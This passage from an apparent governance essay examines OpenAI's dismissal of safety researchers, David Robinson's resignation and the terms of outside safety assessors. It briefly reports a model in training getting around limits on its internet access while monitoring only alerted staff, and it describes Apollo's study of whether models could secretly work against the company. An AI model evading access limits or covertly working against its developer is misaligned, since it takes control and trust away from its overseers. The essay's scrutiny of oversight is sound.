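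The executives also had an interest in how much METR could see. Glaese wanted to keep outside groups from viewing OpenAI's intellectual property, according to the company, while Korbak argued internally that METR would not get enough access. Both positions are reasonable. But Glaese was in charge of research and safety, and an inquiry into a failed test could easily reflect on her area. Somebody else should have settled the disagreement, and it is unclear who did.

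The researchers addressed their letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside assessors, to keep models' reasoning readable, and to state clearly how staff may work with outside groups. OpenAI's leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group, so the board committee is probably the best placed of these bodies to question the executives behind the dismissals. It could review the confidential evidence and tell staff whether the decision was sound without publishing the details. It is unclear whether it has done so. The executives answered as "our research leaders", which makes it hard to know who would be responsible if the dismissals proved to be a mistake.

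### Why directors need staff who speak up

A director can't judge an executive from what that executive chooses to report. If the head of security in the hospital case had said nothing about the untested checks, the board would have seen a release that met its date. After the break-ins, the head of product could have said that nobody had warned him. Her objection would let the directors distinguish bad luck from carelessness. Delaware's oversight duty also depends on such warnings.

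The dismissals matter to executive accountability even if OpenAI was right to make them. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. This is second-hand, and he is hardly neutral. But whether or not other employees believe the three were innocent, being unsure what is allowed is enough to make them more cautious, because it is safer to avoid anything that might be forbidden. Executives then face fewer awkward questions, and the board sees a record that looks better than the facts justify.

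David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI the same autumn shows another way for warnings to get lost. He had led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches, according to Globes' *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר*. In an essay in The Atlantic, he argued that OpenAI's culture was too optimistic about fixing problems as they came up. One of his examples was a model in training that got around limits on its internet access. The monitoring system should have shut the model down automatically, but it only alerted staff.

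Robinson doesn't seem to have left because anyone silenced him. He could have stayed and fought for changes in staffing and culture, but he and his colleagues were always busy with the next project, according to Playtech.ro's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate*, which relays a Business Insider report. He concluded that outside pressure would do more. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, and the shelved release partly supports this.

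Like Bonta, Robinson blames a culture, which makes it difficult to hold anyone responsible. Thompson had the same complaint about the 11 September commission. But executives set the launch dates that kept Robinson's team busy, and someone was responsible for making sure the automatic shutdown worked. A British bank must make one senior manager answerable for its culture. Such a rule would at least have given Robinson and the board a particular person to take complaints and questions to, though it may sound artificial.

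Employees can sometimes put pressure on an executive without going through the board. According to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026), Brockman told staff in early October that he had no plans to give a second $25 million to Leading the Future, a political fund concerned with AI. Lovely (2026), drawing on internal messages in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, credited the staff for his decision. Although the dispute was about politics and giving way did not delay any product, it suggests that OpenAI's employees have some influence over even its second most powerful executive when enough of them object together.

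### Assessors inside the company

Outside assessors could give directors information that does not depend on executives or on employees' courage to speak up. On 12 September Altman welcomed the idea of giving independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company linked the agreements to its promise of independent assessment under the White House accord.

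Mowshowitz set out the terms on his blog, thezvi.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether anyone would notice | Can't freely publish what employees tell it |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind | A narrower inquiry than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of how models behave | Can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
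| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because the conclusion is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its findings. Apollo can publish something an employee said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may report OpenAI's refusal to confirm it.

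These terms would let Apollo publish a good deal about models, but they are less suited to finding out about executives. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a vice president ignored her warning about a test. There may be no log or dataset that proves it, in which case OpenAI would have to confirm the story before Apollo could publish it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined to confirm a claim, which would be useful, but readers might not learn what the claim was.

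The engineer may also find it hard to reach Apollo. OpenAI chooses in advance which employees the assessors can talk to. If anyone else approaches them, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff would probably have argued about a test before it went wrong.

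The three dismissed researchers regard the arrangement as a retreat from Altman's promise. Balesni wrote that in his last week at OpenAI he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access that fell well short of what Altman had promised. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, also objects that the company has a say in who joins some of the assessors' teams. OpenAI says that no standards for this kind of work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also says that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list, and that its researchers are sharing some of their most sensitive tools.

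OpenAI's arrangement is better than having no assessors, and no law forced the company to accept it. Anthropic appears to have gone further. It agreed to give METR's staff employee-like access to its offices, tools and systems, and told its own employees to share information with them, except for a few categories such as model architectures. An Anthropic engineer who worries about an executive's decision therefore seems to have an easier way to tell an outsider than an OpenAI engineer does.

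As Mowshowitz points out, none of OpenAI's four assessors has the job of checking whether the company follows its own safety commitments. Transluce may come closest in early 2027, when it hopes to study how test results affect release decisions. The study could show outsiders who made a release decision and what they knew at the time.

It is also unclear whether the assessors will report to the board's Safety and Security Committee, as the White House accord suggests, or only to the staff they work with. If Apollo could take the engineer's story to the directors privately, the directors could question the vice president even if Apollo never published it.
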